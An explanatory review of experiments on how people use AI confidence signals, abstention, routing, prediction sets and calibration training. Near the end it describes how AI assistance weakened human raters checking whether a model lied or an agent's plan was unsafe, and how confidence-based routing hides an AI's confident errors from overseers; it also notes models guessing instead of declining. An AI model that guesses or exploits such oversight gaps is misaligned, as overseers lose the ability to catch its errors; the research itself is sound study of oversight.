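Without a hedge, readers can judge a chatbot's answer only by its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.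 Unlike Kim's random hedges, the new wording reflected the model's uncertainty.

### Percentages, labels and phrases

Chatbot designers also have to choose whether to express confidence in words or numbers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several options on 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or nothing.

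People rated high-confidence answers as slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale. There was no reliable sign that this gap depended on whether people saw a label, a bubble, a percentage or a sentence. People trusted answers with labels slightly more than those with percentages, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the differences between the forms disappeared.

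These are ratings of a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show which form makes people accept or check answers more often. Lower trust in answers with percentages isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers equally often, so people would have done best to ignore the signals.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

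Someone who reads 85% as a probability still expects about one answer in seven to be wrong, but someone who reads it as a record of checking has no reason to check again. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they show that a precise number can be unclear even to people who ask for one.

When an answer turned out to be wrong, trust also fell furthest among people who had seen a high-confidence signal. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err on the side of stating low confidence. That might protect users' trust, but it could also lead people to reject correct answers, an effect the experiment did not measure.

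### Scores for a whole answer, its steps or its words

A single score can hide differences within an answer. A chatbot might assign high confidence to the claim that an infection is dangerous in pregnancy but low confidence to its list of foods that carry it. Showing the uncertainty of each part could help people decide what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. As in Kim's experiment, the model was right on four of them.

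The first group saw the answers without an uncertainty signal. The second saw a bar with a single score, estimated by the model, for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability, and could set a threshold to hide the fainter marks. Everyone could follow links in the answer or use a search panel.

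Marking uncertainty on single words increased agreement with the AI to 73%, compared with 67% among people who saw no signal. The bar and the diagram did not significantly change agreement. None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

The table below shows these results alongside those for hedging phrases. The first two rows compare hedged with unhedged answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and the other three compare each display tested by Villavicencio and colleagues with no display.

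| Signal | Change in agreement when the AI was right | Change in agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | −3 points | −8 points |
| Impersonal doubt | −12 points | −15 points |
| One score for the whole answer | −6 points | +3 points |
| A score for each step | −1 point | 0 points |
| Marks on single words | +6 points | +6 points |

Marks on words raised agreement by the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so they did not make people more selective. The whole-answer score seems to have made people agree less often with right answers and more often with wrong ones, but the displays did not differ significantly in how much more often people agreed with right answers than with wrong ones. The hedging phrases come closest to the desired pattern, but by the formula above, the first-person phrases would raise accuracy only with an AI that is right less than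 about 74% of the time, and the impersonal ones only below about 57%. These limits are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis and assume that people would react to a better AI in the same way.

### Why a sign of doubt can reassure

Marking uncertain words may have made people accept more answers because many of these participants were already sceptical. In comments after the experiment, people in every group mentioned checking the AI's answers because they knew that chatbots make mistakes. A signal lowers acceptance only if it shows more doubt than people already had, so a sceptical person may find an answer with only a few red words more reassuring than one with no uncertainty display.

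Suppose an answer has 80 words, and four are marked red because the model gave them a low probability. Readers may take the other 76 as confirmed. But a word may have a low probability only because the model could have worded the same point differently. The red words might include "typically" and "around", while a false central claim stays unmarked because the model had only one likely way to word it. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that marking words gives "local reassurance". They also used the model's raw confidence, which is often too high when the model is wrong.

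The experiment did not test these explanations, and the rise in agreement was only just significant. Some people used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

With the diagram, people clicked on links for 32% of questions before answering, compared with 56% without any signal, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They also reported using the AI's answer more often. One participant explained that the tool already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such a display as a substitute for checking facts elsewhere.

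People shown the uncertainty diagram searched for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. People without a signal searched for 34% of questions overall, so those with the diagram may mainly have skipped searches they didn't need. That would save effort without improving accuracy, because they would search no more often when the AI was wrong. People with the diagram still agreed with about half of the AI's wrong answers.

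The diagram also made people less confident in their own final answers (3.96 out of 5, against 4.25 without a signal). Its effect on their confidence in the AI is unclear, because that confidence was slightly lower than in the group without a signal in one of the paper's analyses and higher in another.

It is also unclear how much of this is due to the level of detail, because the three displays also looked different and measured uncertainty in different ways. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that real systems would differ in the same ways, so giving the displays a common format would be artificial. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three possible products, but it cannot show whether people would react differently to one kind of score at three levels of detail.

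### A general warning against marks on each answer

The marks that Bo and colleagues put on improbable words did not work well either. Their experiment compared the marks with a standard disclaimer, which encouraged people to verify GPT-4o's answer, and an "implicit answer", which gave guidance on the problem without stating the model's conclusion. Each of the 400 participants saw the advice either unchanged or in one of these three forms, on both the law school questions and the bean-counting task. Whether the advice was good or bad was random.

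The three changes reduced overreliance, but mostly because people relied less on the advice in general, rejecting more good advice as well as more bad advice. Marking uncertain words affected reliance the least and gave people a worse impression of the advice. Implicit answers helped people on both tasks keep their own answer when it was better, but people took much longer to use them.

Only the disclaimer made reliance more appropriate overall, and only on the law school questions. This is surprising, because a disclaimer that appears with every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Any improvement must have come from what people did after reading it, such as going through the argument again. The text of a reasoning question contains everything needed to find the mistake, but a photograph of a jar of beans gives people much less to check, which may be why the disclaimer didn't help there.

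In some conditions, people also gained more confidence after wrongly deciding whether to follow the advice than after deciding correctly. A signal can therefore reduce overreliance but still leave people more confident in their remaining mistakes.

Bo's result seems to conflict with the higher agreement that Villavicencio and colleagues found for marked words. However, Bo's participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the marks, which is at least one important difference between the experiments. A red word may give people who already have an answer an excuse to keep it, while people without one may mostly notice how much of the text is unmarked. No experiment has tested this explanation. Marks on words did not make people clearly better at choosing which advice to follow in either study.

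### Chance or ignorance

A designer could also tell people whether the model is unsure because of chance in the outcome or because of gaps in its knowledge. The distinction should matter for how much weight people give to advice. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate the price of a house. Each estimate misses the typical price of such houses by an independent error, of typical size $s$ for the person and $a$ for the AI. The actual price then differs from the typical one by chance, with a typical size of $c$. If the person puts weight $w$ on the advice, the average squared error of the final estimate is

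$$w^2a^2 + (1-w)^2s^2 + c^2$$

The best weight is $s^2/(s^2+a^2)$, the same as in the case without chance. The chance term adds the same amount to the error whatever the person does, so only the AI's ignorance gives them a reason to prefer their own estimate.

In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) studied whether people make this distinction. In the first of two experiments, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, such as the number of bedrooms. They then saw an AI's price range and could revise their estimate. The researchers told half of them that the range's width came from variation in the data, and the other half that it came from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Everyone had to pass a test on what their explanation meant.

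People gave the advice less weight as the range widened, whichever explanation they had heard. When their first estimate lay outside the range, raising the uncertainty from 10% to 90% lowered the weight from about 0.84 to 0.57 if they were told the cause was chance, and from about 0.82 to 0.42 if they were told it was ignorance. The formula also gives a steeper fall for ignorance, but the difference between the two causes was not significant (p = 0.08), though the paper's conclusion treats it as a finding. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference, so it doesn't show that people ignore the cause either.

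In the second experiment, another 80 people priced 16 houses. Half saw only the overall range. The others also saw separate ratings, from very low to very high, of the uncertainty due to chance and the uncertainty due to the AI's lack of knowledge. The separate ratings did not significantly change the average weight people gave the advice (0.45 with them and 0.48 without). Among the people who saw the ratings, both kinds of uncertainty lowered the weight by similar amounts. The average weight fell from 0.88 when both were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. In at least half of the responses at the very high level, people ignored the advice completely.

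Separate ratings seemed to make people reject the advice outright more often when one of the ratings was high. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically, but the words "very high" could also have simply made them cautious. They found this pattern in an exploratory analysis and did not examine whether the rejections led to better estimates.

People who treated the two causes alike may have been acting reasonably. In the first experiment, the researchers placed the middle of the range further from the true price as the range widened, whichever explanation they gave, so wide ranges were worse advice in both cases. To find out whether people benefit from knowing the cause, researchers would need an AI that attributes its uncertainty to ignorance only when people have better information than it does.

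Unlike a percentage, a range can also include the person's own first estimate, and a wide range is more likely to. People whose estimate was inside the range moved much less towards its middle, perhaps because they felt that the AI agreed with them. When an AI is very uncertain, its range can therefore seem to confirm almost any guess.

### Marks that show where to look

The clearest evidence that a signal can direct attention to probable errors comes from a task in which people could see the errors themselves. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes a model had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects in street scenes. Such boxes serve as training data for self-driving cars. A model can be certain that an object is a car and still draw the box in slightly the wrong place.

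Half of the participants saw ordinary boxes, while the others saw boxes with borders coloured from blue, where the model's uncertainty about the position was low, to red, where it was high. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a carefully drawn one, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

| | Average overlap | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
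| Model alone | 86.9% | Not applicable |
| People with ordinary boxes | 88.3% | 26.7 seconds |
| People with coloured borders | 89.0% | 24.8 seconds |

The colours added only 0.7 percentage points, but that made people's improvement over the model about 50% larger. The gain in speed is less certain because it was significant in only one of the paper's two main analyses. Neither gain was significant on easy images. The boxes were significantly more accurate on medium-difficulty images, and people were significantly faster on the hardest ones.

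More importantly, the colours changed which boxes people corrected. Without them, people adjusted boxes with low model uncertainty more often than those with high uncertainty, so they spent effort on boxes that already fitted well. The colours reversed this pattern, with people editing high-uncertainty boxes more and low-uncertainty boxes less. If the colours had only made people more cautious, they would have edited more boxes of both kinds.

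Several conditions probably made this possible. The researchers had adjusted the uncertainty scores to match the model's actual errors, and each colour applied to one box rather than a whole image. Anyone who looked closely at a red box could see whether it fitted the car. The researchers had also told participants to pay particular attention to red boxes, so the colours may do less for people who have to work out their meaning alone.

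People edited blue boxes less, so if the scores were wrong, they would be more likely to leave a misplaced blue box uncorrected than if it had no colour. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to inspect some blue boxes regularly. They did not include a group that saw misleading colours, so it is unknown how quickly people would notice that the colours were unreliable.

An uncertainty signal in the right place helps only if people can understand it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need each day and how many would be absent. One version showed only the most likely value. Another added a lighter band around it, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain,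 and a button that opened an explanation of the band. A third version also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

Participants could easily tell which days needed a change of staffing, naming 94% of them even with the bands. But when asked for the days when the forecast of care needs was most certain, they named only 41% of them. They named 44% of the days when the forecast of absences was least certain, and most of their answers to that question were wrong. Seeing past forecasts raised the figure for absences to 75% but did not significantly change the one for care needs.

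The bands lowered people's average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. With past forecasts added, it was 4.44, not significantly different from either other version. Some loss of confidence may be appropriate when a tool shows that its forecasts are uncertain, but people who can't tell which days are uncertain can only become less sure of the whole plan.

Task performance did not change significantly, but the bands were unlikely to help with the questions Rollwagen and colleagues used to measure it. People had to identify which days needed action, when care needs were lowest and when absences were highest, and they could do all of this from the forecast line alone. Ward managers also can't check a forecast of next month's absences the way an annotator can check a box around a car. They could use a wide band to decide where to arrange spare cover, but the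 researchers did not ask them to make that decision.

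## Withholding advice, routing hard cases and helping people check

A system can act on its uncertainty without displaying it. It can withhold advice when the model is unsure (abstention), or decide the cases where the model is confident and send the rest to a person (routing). It can also show people evidence and let them decide. All of these options spare users from interpreting a percentage, but require people to decide well without the AI's answer.

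### Giving no advice when the model is unsure

People accept weak AI advice partly because it looks the same as strong advice. Abstention prevents this by withholding the weak advice.

Many language models guess instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a wrong answer costs a model points and declining to answer doesn't. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

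$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. If the first gives wrong answers to 60% of the remaining 40 questions and declines the rest, it gives 24 wrong answers, and someone who accepts every answer it gives is right just over 70% of the time. If the second gives wrong answers to only 5% of the remaining questions, it gives two wrong answers, and the same person is right 97% of the time.

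A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models compared but declined to answer 57% of the answerable questions.

Users also dislike it when a chatbot refuses to answer. Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate a chatbot's responses over 18 exchanges. Some responses were correct and others were plausible but false. In four of the five groups, the chatbot also refused some questions. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction when refusals were rare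 but not when they were frequent. People rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did.

The participants only rated responses, so the study can't show whether they would have acted on the false ones. But the ratings suggest that training models on user satisfaction could reward guessing.

### How people treat the advice that remains

Abstention could also change how people respond when the AI does give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

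One group got advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions from the third to the sixth. The researchers told the second group that the AI gave advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, but they chose the decisions without advice at random. All the advice in both groups recommended a good option, so withholding some of it couldn't make the rest more accurate.

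The study used the last two decisions to measure the effect. Both groups got advice on them, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so accepting the advice meant switching options.

| | Always advised | Sometimes no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who switched | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who switched | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Self-rated experts' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
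| Other participants' mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The experts were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. Abstention raised switching by 15.1 percentage points among them and lowered it by 5.3 points among everyone else. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.016), although the fall among the others could be due to chance. There were about three other participants for each expert, so the average effect was close to zero, which would hide the difference between the groups if it were reported alone.

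Abstention seems to have kept the experts receptive to advice, rather than making them more receptive. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, those who always got advice changed their answer 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who experienced abstention, the rate went from 61% to 67%. This comparison is based on only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that mental burden explains the pattern. Confident users have to reconcile each recommendation with an opinion they already hold, so they have less work to do when the AI withholds advice. Less confident users get no such relief, because they then face a decision they find hard without help. The burden ratings fit this account, but the researchers estimate that lower burden accounted for only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2) of the 15.1-point increase in experts' switching.

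They still attribute the effect to burden because abstention had almost no remaining direct effect in their model. But the model assumes that any direct effect is the same for experts and others. With opposite effects in the two groups, a single estimate would be close to zero whatever role burden played. The control group also got contrary advice on the decisions where the other group got no advice. The researchers found no sign that irritation at being contradicted caused the difference, but much of the difference remains unexplained.

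Real systems would abstain when the model is unsure, not at random. If people are less accurate than the AI on those cases, withholding advice makes their answers worse, and they would have to become more receptive to advice on other cases to make up for the loss.

### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, examined what to tell people about the cases a model leaves to them. Their 198 participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs, meaning it was too unsure to classify them itself. Depending on the photograph, participants saw a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both or neither.

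People were right on 58.4% of photographs when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw the deferral notice alone. The researchers suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder. Showing people a prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

People followed the predictions more when they were unsure, which fits the self-doubt view. Compared with no message, a correct prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to what people thought before seeing any advice. Without messages, people agreed with 70% of the AI's correct answers but only 45% of its wrong ones, so wrong predictions could change more people's answers.

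The researchers had selected the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. If $a$ is its accuracy on deferred cases, showing the prediction changes people's accuracy by about

$$5.1a - 8.7(1-a)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $a$ is above 63%. The model was right on 58% of all the photographs it deferred, so its predictions would probably have done slight harm in practice too. Bondi and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other tasks or to experts.

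Withholding predictions can also change which mistakes people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of AI advice to clinicians, found less harm from wrong advice overall but more false negatives, cases where clinicians missed a condition that was present. If a missed condition is much worse than a false alarm, withholding predictions could make outcomes worse even if average accuracy rises.

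### How a confidence threshold works

With routing, the AI decides many cases with no human involvement. A developer first collects cases with known answers and records the AI's answer, the AI's confidence and a person's independent answer for each. The developer then tries many confidence thresholds, scoring the AI's answer where its confidence is above the threshold and the person's answer everywhere else. They keep the threshold with the highest accuracy and test it on new cases, because the best of many thresholds will seem more accurate than it is on the cases used to choose it.

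If the system sends a share $p$ of cases to people, who are right on $h$ of them while the AI would have been right on $a$ of them, the gain over the AI alone is

$$p \times (h - a)$$

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this worked. Online raters and an AI fact-checker separately judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached the same verdict.

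On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Those sentences were 14.6% of the total, so sending them to the raters raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which inflates the gain slightly, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

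### Why routing often gains little

Routing gained almost nothing on a wider range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* covers subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception by an AI. On 952 test questions, the language model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of lay raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules were right 69.3% of the time. One of them used people's answers only if the AI's confidence was below one threshold and the people's confidence was above another.

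A gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of that size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. The result therefore doesn't establish that routing helped.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions they were. Even on the questions where the AI was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so handing people all of those questions would have lowered accuracy. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

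People and models were more evenly matched in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Its 3,957 questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, so perfect routing, which sends each question to whichever would get it right, would have reached 78%.

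The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported the routing rule that happened to do best on the test questions. Routing was still 0.3 points worse, on average, than using either the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. This comparison is demanding because it assumes the designer already knows whether people or the AI are better at each kind of task. But it shows that even when there are plenty of errors for people to correct, the system needs a signal that identifies those errors.

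### Offering several answers

If a model scores two answers about equally, a system can show both. A prediction set lists every answer that the model scores above a threshold, so it gets longer as the model's uncertainty increases.

Developers usually choose the cut-off using a method called conformal prediction. Suppose they want the set to include the right answer 90% of the time. They take 1,000 cases with known answers, record the probability the model assigned to the right answer in each, and find the value that about 900 of those probabilities meet or exceed. If this value is 0.15, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For an image to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.50 for "dog", 0.30 for "bear" and 0.12 for "cat", the user would see "dog" and "bear".

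The 90% is an average over cases like those used to set the cut-off. If three-quarters of the cases were easy, the sets could include the right answer in 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones and still average 90%. On a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers shows the user only that the model is unsure, much like abstention.

A set also helps only if people can recognise the right answer in it. Let $c$ be the chance that the set includes the right answer, and $s$ the chance that people then pick it. If they always choose from the set, they are right on $c \times s$ of cases. That beats their own accuracy $h$ only if

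$$s > \frac{h}{c}$$

Two experiments tested whether people can choose well from a list of answers. In both, the number of answers was fixed, so people couldn't tell from the length of the list how unsure the model was.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The 0.6-point lead over the AI amounts to less than one of the 122 questions.

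Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and only the larger gain was statistically significant. People therefore improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, not by correcting its mistakes. A small, uncertain gain on the questions the AI got wrong doesn't show that its suggestions misled people, although the researchers call this pattern overreliance. Better evidence of overreliance is that participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

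Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding how the model ranked them, but on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the candidates. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but the right one was among the three listed, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% of the time on questions about emotional conversations. Random choice would have been right 33% of the time. The top-ranked wrong answer must have seemed more convincing to people, even with its rank hidden.

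The harm may be greater here than with two answers because Shi and colleagues used questions at every level of confidence. More of people's initial answers were right than on the low-confidence questions, so more could be changed to wrong ones. The researchers caution that their comparison doesn't show that the assistance caused the change.

### What this means for human oversight

These experiments matter for human oversight of AI, in which people check a model's outputs for mistakes or harmful behaviour. Overseers are most useful when they catch what the AI misses, and the candidate answers made people worse at this even though average accuracy hardly changed. The share of questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

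If developers train a model on human judgements that repeat an AI's errors, they may reinforce those errors while believing that people have checked the data. Confidence-based routing also lets errors through, because people never see the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. Developers who want to find deceptive outputs therefore can't use the AI's confidence alone to choose what people inspect.

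These results come from lay raters recruited online. Specialists might be better at resisting wrong suggestions, especially in their own field. But many of the judgements that developers use to train and test models come from similar raters, so the problem extends beyond the experiments.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people on the cases they receive. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output, and another group worked without it. Each group had about 72 people. The comparison focused on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

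Showing only search results and selected quotations worked best. Raters in this group couldn't see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, they were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, which was not a significant difference.

When the AI was right, adding its reasoning and verdicts raised people's accuracy to 86%, but when it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than people working alone. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also produced overreliance. A version modelled on a debate, in which people saw one argument for each side, neither helped nor hurt.

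A quotation can make checking easier, much like the highlighted path in the maze studies, and it can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. But the AI chooses what to quote, so a misleading selection could influence people even if the AI gives no verdict.

In a further round, raters had evidence to help them, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy overall, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the unaided answers came from the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again in the later one.

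Later results suggest that practice may well have played a part. Unaided raters' accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, evidence no longer helped significantly, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. Help designed for beginners can therefore hinder them as they improve.

### Training people to judge their own confidence

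Besides changing what the AI provides, designers can help people judge when their own answers are right. *Are You Really Sure?* compares three ways to do this: asking people to consider why they might be wrong, having them treat their answers as bets, and giving them feedback on how their confidence compares with their accuracy.

A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It groups a person's answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

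$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

$n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. For example, a person might give 60 answers at 90% confidence and get 70% of them right, then give 40 answers at 60% confidence and get 60% of them right. Their error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

When people worked without an AI, considering the opposite and getting feedback both reduced this error, but betting did not reduce it significantly. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding, so the researchers chose feedback for an experiment in which 117 people predicted incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence.

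People trained with feedback were more likely than those without the training to follow whichever was more confident, the AI or themselves. They also showed less underreliance and gave more accurate final answers, but overreliance did not fall significantly. Before seeing any advice, they were right 78% of the time. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from getting better at the task, especially since the training didn't significantly improve accuracy when they disagreed with the AI.

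However, trained people made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. In those cases, following the more confident side tends to lead to the wrong answer.

### The order in which to test these options

A designer should begin with tests that need no new interface, because they show whether the more expensive ones have any chance of success.

1. Have people and the AI answer the same cases separately, then group the cases by the AI's confidence. Measure the accuracy of each side in every group and how often only the person is right. If people are less accurate than the AI even where it is least confident, sending them those cases unaided will make the results worse.

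2. Simulate routing on new cases. Measure the gain over the better of the two sides alone, and count the confident errors that people would never see. Small gains need large samples. If routing changes whether the answer is right on 2% of cases, detecting a gain of 0.4 points reliably takes about 10,000 cases.

3. Give people the uncertain cases and randomly vary what they see: nothing from the AI, a notice that it deferred, its evidence, or its answer. Measure the time they take, and their accuracy separately where the AI is right and where it is wrong. An overall average can hide a loss of useful corrections.

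4. If people must decide every case themselves, compare an AI that abstains with one that always advises. Measure accuracy on the cases without advice as well as switching to right and wrong suggestions on the others. Record mental burden, and report the results separately for people with high and low confidence in their own expertise.

5. Test confidence displays, prediction sets and self-confidence training if the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well. Include a group that sees the same suggestions without the added help, and measure whether people switch more selectively or just more often.

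6. Repeat the comparison once users have had practice, and again whenever the model changes. Keep giving people a random sample of the AI's confident cases without showing them its answers, and measure how many errors they find.
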